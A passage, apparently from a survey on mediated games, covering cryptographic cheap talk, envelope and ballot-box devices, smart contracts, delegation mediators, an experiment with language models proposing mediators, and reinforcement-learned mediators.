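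When players' payoffs fall as they compute more, a game may have no Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if randomizing takes more computation than always playing the same move, a player who finds all three moves equally good would rather play a fixed move, which the opponent can then beat. The revelation principle can also fail. The proofs against cheating may be weaker, because a player who expects an honest partner has a reason to skip the checks.

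Halpern and Pass studied when a protocol can replace a mediator in every game, including games in which computing lowers a player's payoff. They found that, under mild assumptions, a protocol can do this if and only if it meets a version of the security standard that cryptographers use against players who may do anything. Assuming that players are rational therefore doesn't make the general problem easier. A simpler protocol may be possible only if the designer knows more about the players, for instance that they hate to be caught cheating.

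### If someone can break the code

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, let alone oblivious transfer. A proof would settle whether P equals NP. In practice, protocols rely on particular problems that people have tried and failed to solve quickly. Anyone who could factor large numbers, for example, could read the codes in the dealing protocol above. Column could then look up every card on row's list and pick the one it liked best.

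Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported in a joint statement on December 5 that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but that these do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect the codes used in these protocols.

Designers could build the protocols on newer foundations, such as problems about grids of points called lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, describes a new quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure, but the attack is far from practical against current standards. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without that structure, and some of its results strengthened the case for relying on them.

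In a game without private information, the encryption has to hold only until both players have moved, which is a shorter time than most uses of encryption require. In Chicken, for example, an attack that takes a week would come too late to help either driver. If the players have also encrypted their private information, that information may need protection for much longer.

Blume (2025), in *Correlation through Language Games*, gets past the two-player barrier by assuming limits on language instead of computing. Players are limited in which messages they can produce and understand, and are unsure of each other's limits. A few rounds of public talk can then produce correlated equilibria that are not averages of Nash equilibria and, in Chicken, every correlated equilibrium.

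## Public devices: envelopes, ballot boxes and smart contracts

A device can do a mediator's work in front of all the players instead of hiding it from some of them. Nobody then has to trust the device with a secret, and the players would notice any cheating. But each player must still learn only its own part, which is difficult when the work is done in public.

### One public announcement

The two drivers in Chicken can draw one of the three equally likely cards by playing a version of rock-paper-scissors. Each secretly picks a sign at random and sends it to a machine. The machine announces the winning sign, or the shared sign if they tie, without naming the driver who picked it. Each driver swerves if the machine announces their own sign and goes straight otherwise.

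| | Column: rock | Column: scissors | Column: paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: rock** | "Rock": both swerve | "Rock": only column goes straight | "Paper": only row goes straight |
| **Row: scissors** | "Rock": only row goes straight | "Scissors": both swerve | "Scissors": only column goes straight |
| **Row: paper** | "Paper": only column goes straight | "Scissors": only row goes straight | "Paper": both swerve |

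Each card appears once in every row and every column of the table, so the draw is fair if at least one driver picks at random, as in a jointly controlled lottery. A driver who picked rock and hears "rock" knows that the other driver picked rock or scissors, and that the other is therefore equally likely to swerve or go straight. Swerving is then the better choice, as it is when a mediator advises it. A driver who hears a different sign from the one they picked knows that the other will swerve.

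The table is from Lehrer and Sorin's *One-Shot Public Mediated Talk* (1997), with the symbols renamed. They prove that a device can produce every correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities by receiving a private message from each player and making one public announcement, which a fixed rule determines from the messages without randomness. The best device for Chicken uses four possible messages from each driver and two possible announcements. If the players also report their types, the same method produces communication equilibria. Lehrer and Sorin point out that elections work this way too. Voters know the result and their own vote, so their later actions may be correlated even if no one intended it.

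The method protects only against players who deviate alone. The machine also receives both signs, so it could work out both moves and tip off one driver. But because its rule is deterministic, the drivers can expose a false announcement afterwards by comparing the signs they sent.

### Envelopes in place of the machine

With envelopes, nobody needs to see the signs. The drivers sit at a table and seal the nine announcements into identical envelopes. They pack each line of the table, in order, into a larger envelope, and then continue as follows:

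1. Row reorders the three large envelopes behind its back, so that the one for its sign comes first.
2. The drivers open that one and lay out its three small envelopes, still sealed.
3. Column reorders these behind its back in the same way.
4. The drivers open the first small envelope and destroy all the others.

The large envelopes stop row from rearranging single announcements, which would let it make column swerve every time.

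*Perfect Implementation* (Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali, 2010) describes a similar scheme for any rule with two players and explains why it is unworkable for long reports. If each player's report is 150 bits long, the scheme needs 2³⁰⁰ envelopes, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe.

Their own method adds a ballot box, which shuffles up to five identical envelopes so that nobody knows the new order. The same three researchers had introduced the ballot box in *Rational Secure Computation and Ideal Mechanism Design*, where they showed that it can securely compute any function.

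Chicken needs only one shuffle. For each card, the drivers seal the two moves in separate small envelopes and put both in a large one. They shuffle the three large envelopes, open one, and give each driver the small envelope with that driver's move. They destroy the other two large envelopes unopened.

A mediator that takes reports has to calculate with them, so the device must do this while they stay sealed. Izmalkov and colleagues write each bit as five envelopes, which contain the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for a 0 and 1, 2, 4, 5, 3 for a 1. The basic step turns a sealed order into its inverse, the order that undoes it. Suppose the envelopes contain 1, 2, 4, 5, 3:

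1. An operator openly fills five more envelopes with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and pairs them with the first five in large envelopes. The pairs are 1–1, 2–2, 4–3, 5–4 and 3–5.
2. The ballot box shuffles the five large envelopes.
3. The operator opens them, and then opens the first small envelope of each pair. Everyone might see 4, 1, 3, 5, 2.
4. The operator rearranges the pairs so that the visible numbers run from 1 to 5. The envelopes that are still sealed now contain 1, 2, 5, 3, 4.

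Nobody can learn what the envelopes contained from the visible numbers, because the shuffle makes all 120 orders equally likely regardless of the contents. A similar step combines two sealed orders into one. Fixed sequences of these steps can flip a bit, copy it, or compute the product of two bits. To toss a coin that nobody sees, the operator shuffles a sealed 0 and a sealed 1 and destroys one of them.

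Any mediator's rule can be built from these four operations. Each takes at most 309 handling steps, the number needed for a product, so the total work grows only in proportion to the length of the calculation. Checking that a player has filled its envelopes properly, without revealing the reported bit, takes another 151 steps per bit.

### What makes an implementation perfect

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who offers $1,000 and hears that the price is $999 can't tell whether anyone bid $999. If the auctioneer opens all the bids in public, bidders can check the price but lose their privacy. The ballot box lets everyone check the procedure while revealing only the winner and the price.

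Izmalkov and colleagues call a device a perfect implementation of a rule if it meets these conditions:

- Each player's options match, one for one, the reports it could make under the rule, and lead to the same outcomes.
- Any group of players that pools its information learns exactly what it would have learned under the rule.
- The work grows at most in proportion to the work of calculating the rule.

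The game with the device is then the original game with different labels. It has the same set of equilibria, and they hold exactly instead of up to a small error. Players also get no new way to collude, because they have nothing left to do once they have handed in their envelopes.

Ordinary secure computation falls short of this because the players run it themselves. In *Verifiably Secure Devices*, Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali (2008) note that a player with a ten-bit report has about 1,000 choices under the rule but may have more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to behave in a protocol. For example, the player chooses which random numbers to encrypt with, and colluding players could use such choices as signals. In one standard protocol, a coalition of more than half the players can set the result without anybody noticing. In another, a player who deviates can be the only one to learn the result.

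Even an incidental random number can affect how people play. Izmalkov and colleagues take a version of Chicken in which the three cards give each player 10/3 on average, and add two extra moves for each player. One pair of extra moves pays the row player 100 and the column player nothing, and another does the reverse. Any mismatch is disastrous for both. The players sit in separate rooms, and their private advice about Chicken doesn't help them agree on a pair. A single public random bit would let them agree, and each would then average 50. The numbers that everyone sees in step 3 above provide such a bit.

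The 2008 device prevents this. The operator reads the shuffled numbers privately, rearranges the pairs out of sight, and then publicly shows that the numbers run from 1 to 5. The players see the same thing every time, and the operator learns only a random order. The refinement matters only if somebody wants to keep the players from coordinating and the players have no other way to communicate. Two drivers who can talk, for example, can coordinate by tossing a coin.

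### Coalitions, and the trouble with paper

In the small version of Bárány's protocol, Ann could secretly tell row which number stands for the card on which row alone goes straight. Row could then pick that number every time, and nobody would notice. Lepinski and colleagues argue that in all earlier cheap-talk protocols for more than two players, two colluding players could likewise choose everyone's payoffs without being detected.

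Their 2004 protocol combines encryption with a channel that works like sealed envelopes, in which nobody opens an envelope until all of them have arrived. A player can prove that a sealed secret meets some condition by spreading it over many envelopes and letting another player choose a few to open. If a player breaks off, everyone learns who it was. A coalition of any size then gains no power it wouldn't have with a trusted mediator. The secret-sharing protocols need more than three players for every colluder unless the players have extra tools. The 2004 protocol doesn't need a ballot box, but its security depends on the encryption.

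Envelopes and ballot boxes have no standard digital equivalent, because anyone can copy a digital message and reading it leaves no mark. Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that if half the players may quit, no efficient exchange of messages lets them toss even one fair coin. Lepinski and colleagues conclude that a protocol needs some physical assumption to be completely fair without an honest majority.

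Izmalkov and colleagues accept that their players must be in the same room and watch that no one peeks. They argue that casinos and lotteries already rely on shuffling machines, and that a shuffler is easier to trust than a person who must calculate correctly and then keep a secret for life. That is a fair argument for a few people around a table, but it doesn't help players who can meet only online.

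### Smart contracts with private advice

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. Anyone can read the program, no single player can change it, and it can hold the players' money. But everything it stores is public, so it can't simply draw a card and keep it secret.

Barakbayeva, Cai and colleagues, in *Smart Contracts for Trustless Sampling of Correlated Equilibria* (2025), get around this with a form of oblivious transfer that lets one player fetch an item from another's list without revealing which item it took or seeing the rest. For the three cards in Chicken, their first protocol works like this:

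1. Both drivers pay a deposit into the contract. Row gets a secret random number from a separate contract and uses it to find its own move, which is "swerve" with probability 2/3. Row can later prove that it didn't change the number.
2. Row lists column's possible moves, given its own. If row is to swerve, the list is "swerve, straight". If row is to go straight, the list is "swerve, swerve", so that its length gives nothing away.
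3. Row shuffles the list and publishes a commitment to it, a code that fixes the contents without revealing them.
4. Column picks a position at random and fetches that move by oblivious transfer.
5. The drivers move. They then reveal their random choices, and if row cheated, column can claim row's deposit.

In this version, column discovers a false list only after both have moved, so the deposit must be larger than anything row could gain by cheating. In the second protocol, row also supplies succinct zero-knowledge proofs that it made and encrypted the list correctly. The proofs are short and quick to check, and they let column reject a false list before moving.

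If both players are honest, either protocol takes six transactions, which cost about $4.30 in total at the prices Barakbayeva and colleagues assume. A dispute in the first protocol adds at least 1.7 cents for every entry on the list. In the second, the total with a dispute is fixed at $12 or $14 (the paper gives both figures). If there is a dispute, the second protocol is therefore cheaper for lists of more than about 500 entries, and the first is cheaper for Chicken, which has two entries.

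The deposit can also replace the threats that keep players from quitting two-player protocols. If row hears "swerve", quits, and column gives way, row gets 7 instead of the 4 it expected, so losing a deposit of more than 3 would deter it. But the contract can't stop row from privately showing column its advice, and row's proof about its random number would make the disclosure convincing. Deposits of this kind therefore aren't enough in games where a player who dislikes its advice can gain by revealing it.

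### Smart contracts with public advice

The protocol in *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts* keeps nothing secret. Both players pay deposits, the contract publishes the full draw, and the players move. The contract may be unable to observe their moves, so each player then sends it a confirmation bit, which is 1 if the other player followed the draw and 0 if not. A player loses its deposit if the other sends 0.

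Each player's deposit is the highest payoff it could get anywhere in the game, minus the lowest payoff it could get from the draw, plus 1. With the three cards in Chicken, that is 7 − 2 + 1 = 6. When the card tells both drivers to swerve, a driver who goes straight gets 7 and loses 6, which leaves 1 instead of 6. (The paper's own example arrives at 10 by adding the 2 instead of subtracting it.)

The drivers can do better than they would with the three cards. If the contract always requires both to swerve, each gets 6, and the formula gives a deposit of only 7 − 6 + 1 = 2. A mediator's advice alone can't achieve this, but the deposits change the payoffs so that both drivers comply. Such a contract could even sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

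The contract destroys forfeited deposits, because a player who received the other's deposit would always send 0. It leaves the accuser's deposit alone, because if a complaint cost both players their deposits, nobody would complain and both could cheat freely.

Because the advice is public, the contract can't draw just any outcome. If it drew the one where both drivers go straight, they could agree to swerve instead, confirm each other's moves and keep their deposits. The protocol therefore uses only Pareto-optimal outcomes, where no change would make one player better off without hurting the other. In Chicken, this excludes only the crash. *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts* proves that players who have seen such a draw can't agree on a change of plan that benefits one and harms neither. The draw doesn't have to be a correlated equilibrium. In one game from the previous section,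 no conversation without empty threats could give the players more than 4 each. A contract could give them an average of 5.5 each by tossing a coin between the two outcomes that pay one player 3 and the other 8.

Two practical requirements bring back some of the trust that the contract was meant to remove. The players need a random number that neither can influence, for which the paper suggests a public service such as the one run by NIST, the US standards agency. They must also send their confirmation bits simultaneously, so the paper uses time-lock puzzles, which hide each bit behind a calculation too long for anyone to finish before the deadline.

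### Bribes and extortion

The weakest point is the confirmation bit. It affects only the other player's deposit, so a player is indifferent between sending 0 and 1. The equilibrium assumes that indifferent players report honestly, and the paper appeals to their reputations to explain why.

That makes bribes possible. Suppose the contract assigns "swerve" to both drivers, but row goes straight, so row gets 7 and column gets 2. Row can offer column half a point to confirm falsely that row swerved. Column gains by accepting, and row keeps its deposit and ends up with 6.5, more than the 6 it would have got by obeying. The paper's proof covers renegotiation only between players who have followed the draw, so it doesn't rule this out.

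Players can also use the bit for extortion. A driver might threaten to send 0 unless the other driver pays. This threat is weak on its own, because the victim has no reason to believe that paying will save the deposit. But the extorter can give the victim a reason to rely on the bargain by setting up a second contract. This contract locks up more of the extorter's own money than the extorter is demanding, and destroys it if the extorter takes the payment and still sends 0.

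The victim can respond with a contract of their own, because what happens to the extorter's locked money also depends on the victim's response. *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts* shows that a victim with at least as much money as the extorter can defeat the threat by matching every new contract until the extorter runs out of money. The analysis assumes that the players have no money beyond their deposits and what they earn in the game. Under this assumption, the protocol is safe from extortion if every outcome it draws pays both players the same amount. In Chicken, that means always telling both drivers to swerve, because if only one swerves, the driver who gets 7 can extort money from the driver who gets 2.

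The paper's remaining protection against extortion is the courts. A public contract is evidence of extortion, so an extorter can't demand more than the victim would spend on suing. This requires a court with authority over both players and a way to link each account to a real person. Many blockchains don't provide such a link.

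## Mediators that act on the players' behalf

The deposits in the previous section could sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because a player who defected lost money. A mediator can achieve the same without touching anyone's money if the players let it choose their moves. Take these payoffs, with row's first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
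| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

As Aumann pointed out, advice alone can't help. Cooperating is strictly dominated, meaning it does worse than another action whatever the other player does. Every payoff difference in its obedience constraint is therefore negative, so no correlated equilibrium uses it. The enforcement value of this game is 2.

### Handing over the move

Now suppose each player can either choose a move or delegate the choice to a mediator. The mediator announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. Row's payoffs are then:

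| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Row defects** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Row delegates** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If column chooses its own move, the mediator defects for row, so delegating gives row the same payoff as defecting. If column delegates too, row gets 2 by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Delegating is therefore weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse than any other choice and is better when the other player delegates. Row doesn't have to trust column to delegate, whereas a driver following the best device for Chicken would disobey at the slightest suspicion that the other driver might. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because delegating and defecting give the same payoff against a player who defects.

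The delegation has to be binding, because once both players have delegated, each would like to take back its move and defect for a payoff of 3. If they could do that, the mediator would only be giving advice again, and neither player would follow it.

The players must also know the mediator's rule and believe that the mediator will follow it. If the row player suspected that the mediator might cooperate for a player who delegates alone, delegating would risk a payoff of 0.

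Finally, the mediator has to identify correctly who delegated. If, with probability e, it mistakes a defector for a player who has delegated, then delegating against a defector yields 1 − e, and delegation is no longer weakly dominant. Defecting against a player who delegates yields (1 − e) + 3e = 1 + 2e, so mutual delegation remains an equilibrium only if e is at most 1/2.

The same method works in any game where some outcome gives every player more than a Nash equilibrium does. The mediator chooses the better outcome if everybody delegates, and otherwise plays the Nash equilibrium strategies for the players who delegated. A player who is alone in not delegating can then get no more than its Nash payoff. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to prove that delegation can support the better outcome in subgame perfect equilibrium. In Chicken, for example, a delegation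 mediator can make both drivers swerve every time, which gives them 6 each, compared with at most 5.25 each from a mediator that only gives advice.

### Groups that leave together

In general, a delegation mediator for a game without private information has a rule for every group of players that might delegate, specifying the moves it will make for them, possibly at random. With three players, it needs rules for seven groups. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Mediators in position auctions*, contrast this with a conditional contract, which takes effect only if everybody signs. If some players refuse to delegate, a delegation mediator still acts for the rest, so it can protect them or punish those who refused.

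A mediator that acts on the players' behalf is useful against coalitions. In a strong equilibrium, no group of any size can deviate in a way that benefits all its members. This is a weaker form of k-resilience, required for every k. Few games have a strong equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection isn't one, because both players would gain by switching to cooperation together. Mutual delegation to the mediator is one, because no outcome gives both players more than 2.

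*Strong mediated equilibrium* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2009) defines a strong mediated equilibrium as a strong equilibrium of the game with a mediator. Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* summarizes their existence results for symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and payoffs. A balanced symmetric game has a strong mediated equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff. Balanced means roughly that the players can share what they achieve together so that no group could do better on its own.

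Without that condition, a mediator may still be able to deter groups of up to k players. It can always do so while achieving the highest possible total payoff if k! = 1 × 2 × … × k divides the number of players n. Tennenholtz notes that Israel's parliament has 120 members, which is 5!, so a mediator could deter groups of up to five in any symmetric game among them. The members can't legally hand over their votes, but they could commit to following the mediator's procedure.

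Divisibility matters because it limits what a departing group can guarantee itself. Let s be each player's equal share of the highest possible total, and suppose a group of j players could guarantee itself more than js in total. If n is a multiple of j, the players could split into groups of j that all do this at once, and their total would exceed ns, which is impossible. So the mediator can always choose moves for the other players that hold a departing group to js or less, and at least one member of the group has no reason to leave. If k! divides n, this works for every group size up to k.

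When k! doesn't divide n, the mediator may fail. Suppose any two of three players can take a prize of 6 and split it as they like. Whatever the mediator does, the two players with the lowest payoffs get at most 4 between them, so they can leave, take the prize and both gain.

### Routing

The example of the three drivers from the section on welfare shows what delegation adds. A driver on the fast road gets 24 if alone, 12 if two drivers take it and nothing if all three do. A driver on the slow road always gets 8. With advice, the drivers' total payoff averages 36.

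A mediator that chooses the drivers' roads can send one driver, picked at random, down the fast road and the other two down the slow one. Their total payoff is then 40, or 13.3 each on average. If anyone opts out, the mediator sends all the remaining drivers down the fast road. A driver who opts out alone then gets 8 on the slow road or nothing on the fast one. If two opt out, neither can get more than 12. If all three opt out, their total can't exceed 40. So no group can make all its members better off by opting out.

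This mediator doesn't need to see which road the others take. *Routing Mediators* (Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, 2007) compares mediators that differ in how much information they have. It identifies a class that can produce fair and efficient outcomes in a very wide range of games, in an equilibrium that is stable against coalitions.

### Auctions for advertising

If players have private information, a delegation mediator must collect that too, so each player either acts directly or delegates and reports its type. Ashlagi and colleagues apply this to position auctions, in which search engines sell advertising positions. Higher bidders get positions that receive more clicks. In the next-price version, each winner pays the next bid below its own for every click.

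Suppose the first position brings 10 clicks and the second brings 5. Advertisers A, B and C value a click at 8, 6 and 2. If all three bid their values, A pays 6 per click and earns 10 × (8 − 6) = 20. A could instead bid just below B, take the second position at 2 per click and earn 5 × (8 − 2) = 30, so honest bidding is not an equilibrium.

A Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction makes honesty optimal by charging each winner for the harm its presence does to the others. Without A, B would move up and gain 30, and C would take the second position and gain 10. A therefore owes 40 for its 10 clicks, or 4 per click. By the same reasoning, B owes 2 per click. The mediator can produce these prices without changing the auction's rules, by choosing suitable bids:

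| Advertiser | Value per click | Mediator's bid | Clicks | Price per click | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| **B** | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 20 |
| **C** | 2 | 2 | 0 | – | 0 |

If any advertiser stays out, the mediator bids the reported values of those who delegated. If A stayed out, it would face bids of 6 and 2 and could earn at most 30. B would face 8 and 2 and could still earn only 20. C would have to pay at least 6 for a click worth 2. So whatever the advertisers' values are, each does best by delegating and reporting honestly if the others do the same. The mediator therefore doesn't need to know how likely the different values are.

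A mediator could also deter advertisers from staying out by making very high bids for those who delegated, but then an honest client might lose money because someone else stayed out. Ashlagi and colleagues consider that unrealistic and require that no client who reports honestly can lose money. Their mediator meets this requirement because it never bids more than a client's value when others stay out. They prove that no such mediator exists for position auctions in general if winners pay their own bids, although one exists if the auction breaks ties by time of arrival.

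The mediator may help the advertisers at the expense of the search engine, which is not a player in the game. Ashlagi and colleagues compare this kind of coordination to a bidding ring, but add that satisfied advertisers may bring in more revenue in the long run.

### Two lawyers instead of one mediator

Players can also get the benefits of delegation without sharing a mediator. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a divorcing couple whose dispute is a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can go without a lawyer, hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or hire a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive toward everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer gives the same payoffs as delegating to the mediator above, so it is weakly dominant.

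Conditional promises can contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by letting each commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than on the resulting action. For example, a flexible lawyer needs to know only what kind of lawyer is on the other side. Any player can also decline to commit, and then nobody's commitment can depend on the move that player chooses.

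Their theorem covers every finite two-player game. In each game, a single set of voluntary commitments has a Nash equilibrium for every pair of average payoffs that the players could reach by randomizing jointly, as long as each player gets at least the payoff to which the other could hold them. This is called a folk theorem because a similar result for repeated games was widely known among theorists before anyone published it.

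One of their examples shows why the players may need a joint lottery. If both players fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing, and if neither fights, both get nothing. Fighting is strictly dominant, so advice can't raise either player's payoff above 2. But each player can make a commitment and attach a random number to it. If both make the same commitment, a jointly controlled lottery uses the two numbers to decide who gives way. Otherwise, a player who has made the commitment fights. Each player's expected payoff is 5 if both commit, and a player who refuses gets at most 2.

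*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) extends the result to games with private information. Players who commit no longer need an incentive to obey, but they still need one to report honestly. This requirement can rule out efficient outcomes, as in Myerson's trading example. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* therefore also lets players commit to revealing their information only under certain conditions, and gives examples where this makes an efficient outcome possible but unconditional disclosure doesn't.

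### Language models and their mediators

Someone still has to write the mediator's rule. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a mediator alongside the players. Tewolde and colleagues instead asked language models to design their own mediators and tested whether the models would use them.

They used six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The models played four games:

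- the prisoner's dilemma above;
- a traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers choose prices from 2 to 5 and each wants to undercut the other slightly;
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more and the other whether to share the returns;
- a three-player public goods game, in which contributions help everybody but cost the contributor more than they return.

Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximize its own points. In the mediation version, every player first proposed a mediator by specifying what the mediator would do for each possible number of delegating players. The players then voted for all the proposals they approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, and ties were broken at random. Finally, each player either chose its own move or delegated to the winning mediator.

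The researchers also tested repeated play, reputation and contracts, in which players agree on payments that depend on their actions. Each score below is an average over all four games, on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after simulated selection, in which models with higher payoffs gradually make up more of the population.

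| Mechanism | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation** (two versions) | 0.23 and 0.32 | – |
| **Repeated play** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Mediation** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. With mediation, the two Gemini versions and Claude averaged between 0.85 and 0.87, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.76, Qwen 0.58 and GPT-4o 0.24. GPT-4o and Qwen did not delegate consistently. GPT-4o sometimes recognized that delegating was its dominant choice but picked at random to "stay unpredictable". Other models gained from such mistakes. In the prisoner's dilemma with mediation, Claude averaged 2.08, which is possible only if some opponents cooperated while Claude, or the mediator acting for it, defected.

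Some of the proposed mediators were also poor. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of proposals made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate and cooperate. The rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. But one good proposal is enough if the players recognize it, and in most settings at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time.

Even a perfect designer can't make delegation weakly dominant in every game. In the trust game, an investor who delegates alone needs the mediator to invest only if the other player will share. The mediator can't do this because it knows only how many players delegated. A similar problem arises in the traveler's dilemma, where the best price depends on the other seller's price.

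The score after selection was perfect because the weak models had nearly disappeared from the simulated population, not because they had learned to delegate. GPT-4o would still have scored only 0.25 against the models that remained. Selection also explains why mediation caught up with contracts. GPT-4o and Qwen handled contracts better than delegation, which mattered less as they became rarer.

Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the results for any particular pairing. They also note that universal defection remains an equilibrium with every mechanism they tested. The models usually avoided it, but the theory doesn't guarantee that others will. Newer models have since superseded all six, and the gap between the strong and weak models suggests that the newer ones would delegate more reliably. The experiment can't show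 whether models would trust a real mediator, because the software always carried out the winning rule exactly as announced.

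## Mediators that learn, and mediators that pay

The language models in CoopEval could read every payoff before they proposed a mediator. On a road network or in a market, the payoffs may be unknown in advance, and a good joint plan may involve thousands of moves. The mediator then has to learn by trial and error while the players are learning too. Whenever it changes its behavior, the players adapt, so its earlier experience predicts their next moves less well. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity.

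Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall proposed an early method, correlated Q-learning, in 2003. For each state of the game, it estimates what each combination of actions is worth to each player in the long run. It treats these estimates as the payoffs of a one-shot game, computes a correlated equilibrium and draws the players' actions from it. It then uses the results to improve the estimates, which requires access to every player's rewards.

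### Training a mediator to act for the players

Ivanov and colleagues train a delegation mediator and the players together. Each player learns whether to act for itself or delegate, and the mediator learns what to do for every group that might delegate.

A mediator that maximizes the total payoff of the players who delegate can fail to get everyone to delegate. Suppose three players can each contribute one unit to a pool, which is doubled and split equally among all three. If all three contribute, each gains 1. If only two contribute, they gain 1/3 each and the third gains 4/3. The mediator learns to contribute whenever at least two players delegate, so the third player does better by not delegating and keeping their unit.

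Ivanov and colleagues therefore add two conditions. On average, players who delegate must do at least as well as they would by staying out, and players who stay out must do no better than they would by delegating. The mediator estimates what each player would have received from the other choice. If players lose by delegating, training gives their payoffs more weight in the mediator's goal. If players gain by staying out, training penalizes the mediator for their payoffs.

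In the three-player game, the best mediator that meets both conditions contributes with probability 3/4 when exactly two players delegate. The third player then expects 3/4 × 4/3 = 1 from staying out, the same as from delegating. The trained mediator came close, with a probability of 0.77. A stricter mediator could contribute only if all three delegated, but then if one player stayed out, the other two would lose all the gains from cooperating. Players who are still learning would also find it harder to discover that delegating benefits them.

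The scores below run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible result.

| Players | No mediator | Mediator without the conditions | Mediator with both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| **10** | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| **25** | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

Another game is a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player has a third option, to sacrifice itself. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each player 1, and the sacrifice gives the first player 5 and the second nothing. Without the conditions, the mediator usually sacrificed the second player when both delegated, so the second player almost never delegated. With the conditions, the mediator sacrificed the second player about 40% of the time and otherwise made both cooperate. Both players then delegated at least 98% of the time. Their total payoff was about 4.35, close to 4.5, the highest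 total the second player would accept.

Longer commitments also help. In a two-stage game, the first player loses 1 from cooperation in the first stage and gains 2 from it in the second. The first player delegated in the first stage only 1% of the time when players could decide at each stage whether to delegate, but 99% of the time when they had to decide once for both stages.

Ivanov and colleagues test the players' incentives by letting them learn freely and seeing whether they still delegate. Continued delegation shows only that these learners found nothing better. The games were also simple enough for the researchers to know the best outcome beforehand.

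### Fair turns and public recommendations

*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021), by Stephen McAleer and colleagues, also aims to raise welfare while leaving players free to act for themselves. In the sacrifice game, a mediator limited to Pareto improvements, which hurt nobody, could move the players from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, but it couldn't sacrifice the second player.

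A mediator can also be useful with much less power. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025), in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train one that only decides who moves first. Suppose two people want to go out together, but one prefers a movie and the other a ballet. Whoever chooses first gets 2 and the other gets 1. If the same person always chooses first, the payoffs stay unequal, but if they alternate, each averages 1.5.

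The mediator learns to choose leaders so that the worst-off player does as well as possible. It keeps a record of past payoffs, which lets it reward a fair leader by choosing that leader again. In the experiments, this produced fairer payoffs than the alternatives tested. To limit non-stationarity, the players and the mediator take turns learning, although learning simultaneously usually led to similar results.

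This mediator collects no reports and gives no advice, so there is no need to test whether players report honestly or follow advice. But Dodwadmath and Maghsudi assume that followers always choose the action with the highest immediate payoff. A follower who thought ahead might act differently to influence who leads next.

Private information makes the incentives harder to test. In *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games*, Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025) train a mediator that collects the players' types once and then gives each player a rule for what to do in every state. They compare it to a navigation app that asks drivers where they are going and suggests a route to each. The recommendations are public and involve no randomness, so leaks do no harm, but the mediator can't use private, correlated advice like the cards in Chicken.

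During training, a second learner searches for the most profitable way to combine lying with disobeying. Checking for each separately can miss such plans, as the example of Chicken with a gambler showed. Training also checks whether a player would do better by not reporting at all. It then trades off the total payoff against what players could gain in these ways, so the finished mediator may leave them some reason to cheat.

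Guresti and colleagues tested the method on repeated games, a lane-changing game and congestion games. Total payoffs were competitive with those of programs trained to cooperate, and players had much less to gain from cheating. The estimates of that gain depend on the second learner's search. If it misses a profitable lie, the mediator looks safer than it is.

### Promises that cost almost nothing

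A mediator with money can change the players' incentives directly. Monderer and Tennenholtz studied this in *K-Implementation* (2011), first presented in 2003. Their interested party can only promise payments that depend on what the players do. It can't change the rules, forbid actions or fine anyone, and it assumes only that players avoid dominated strategies. The party may never have to pay, because promising payments for certain outcomes can change the players' behavior so that those outcomes don't occur.

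The stag hunt shows how. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, use these payoffs:

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
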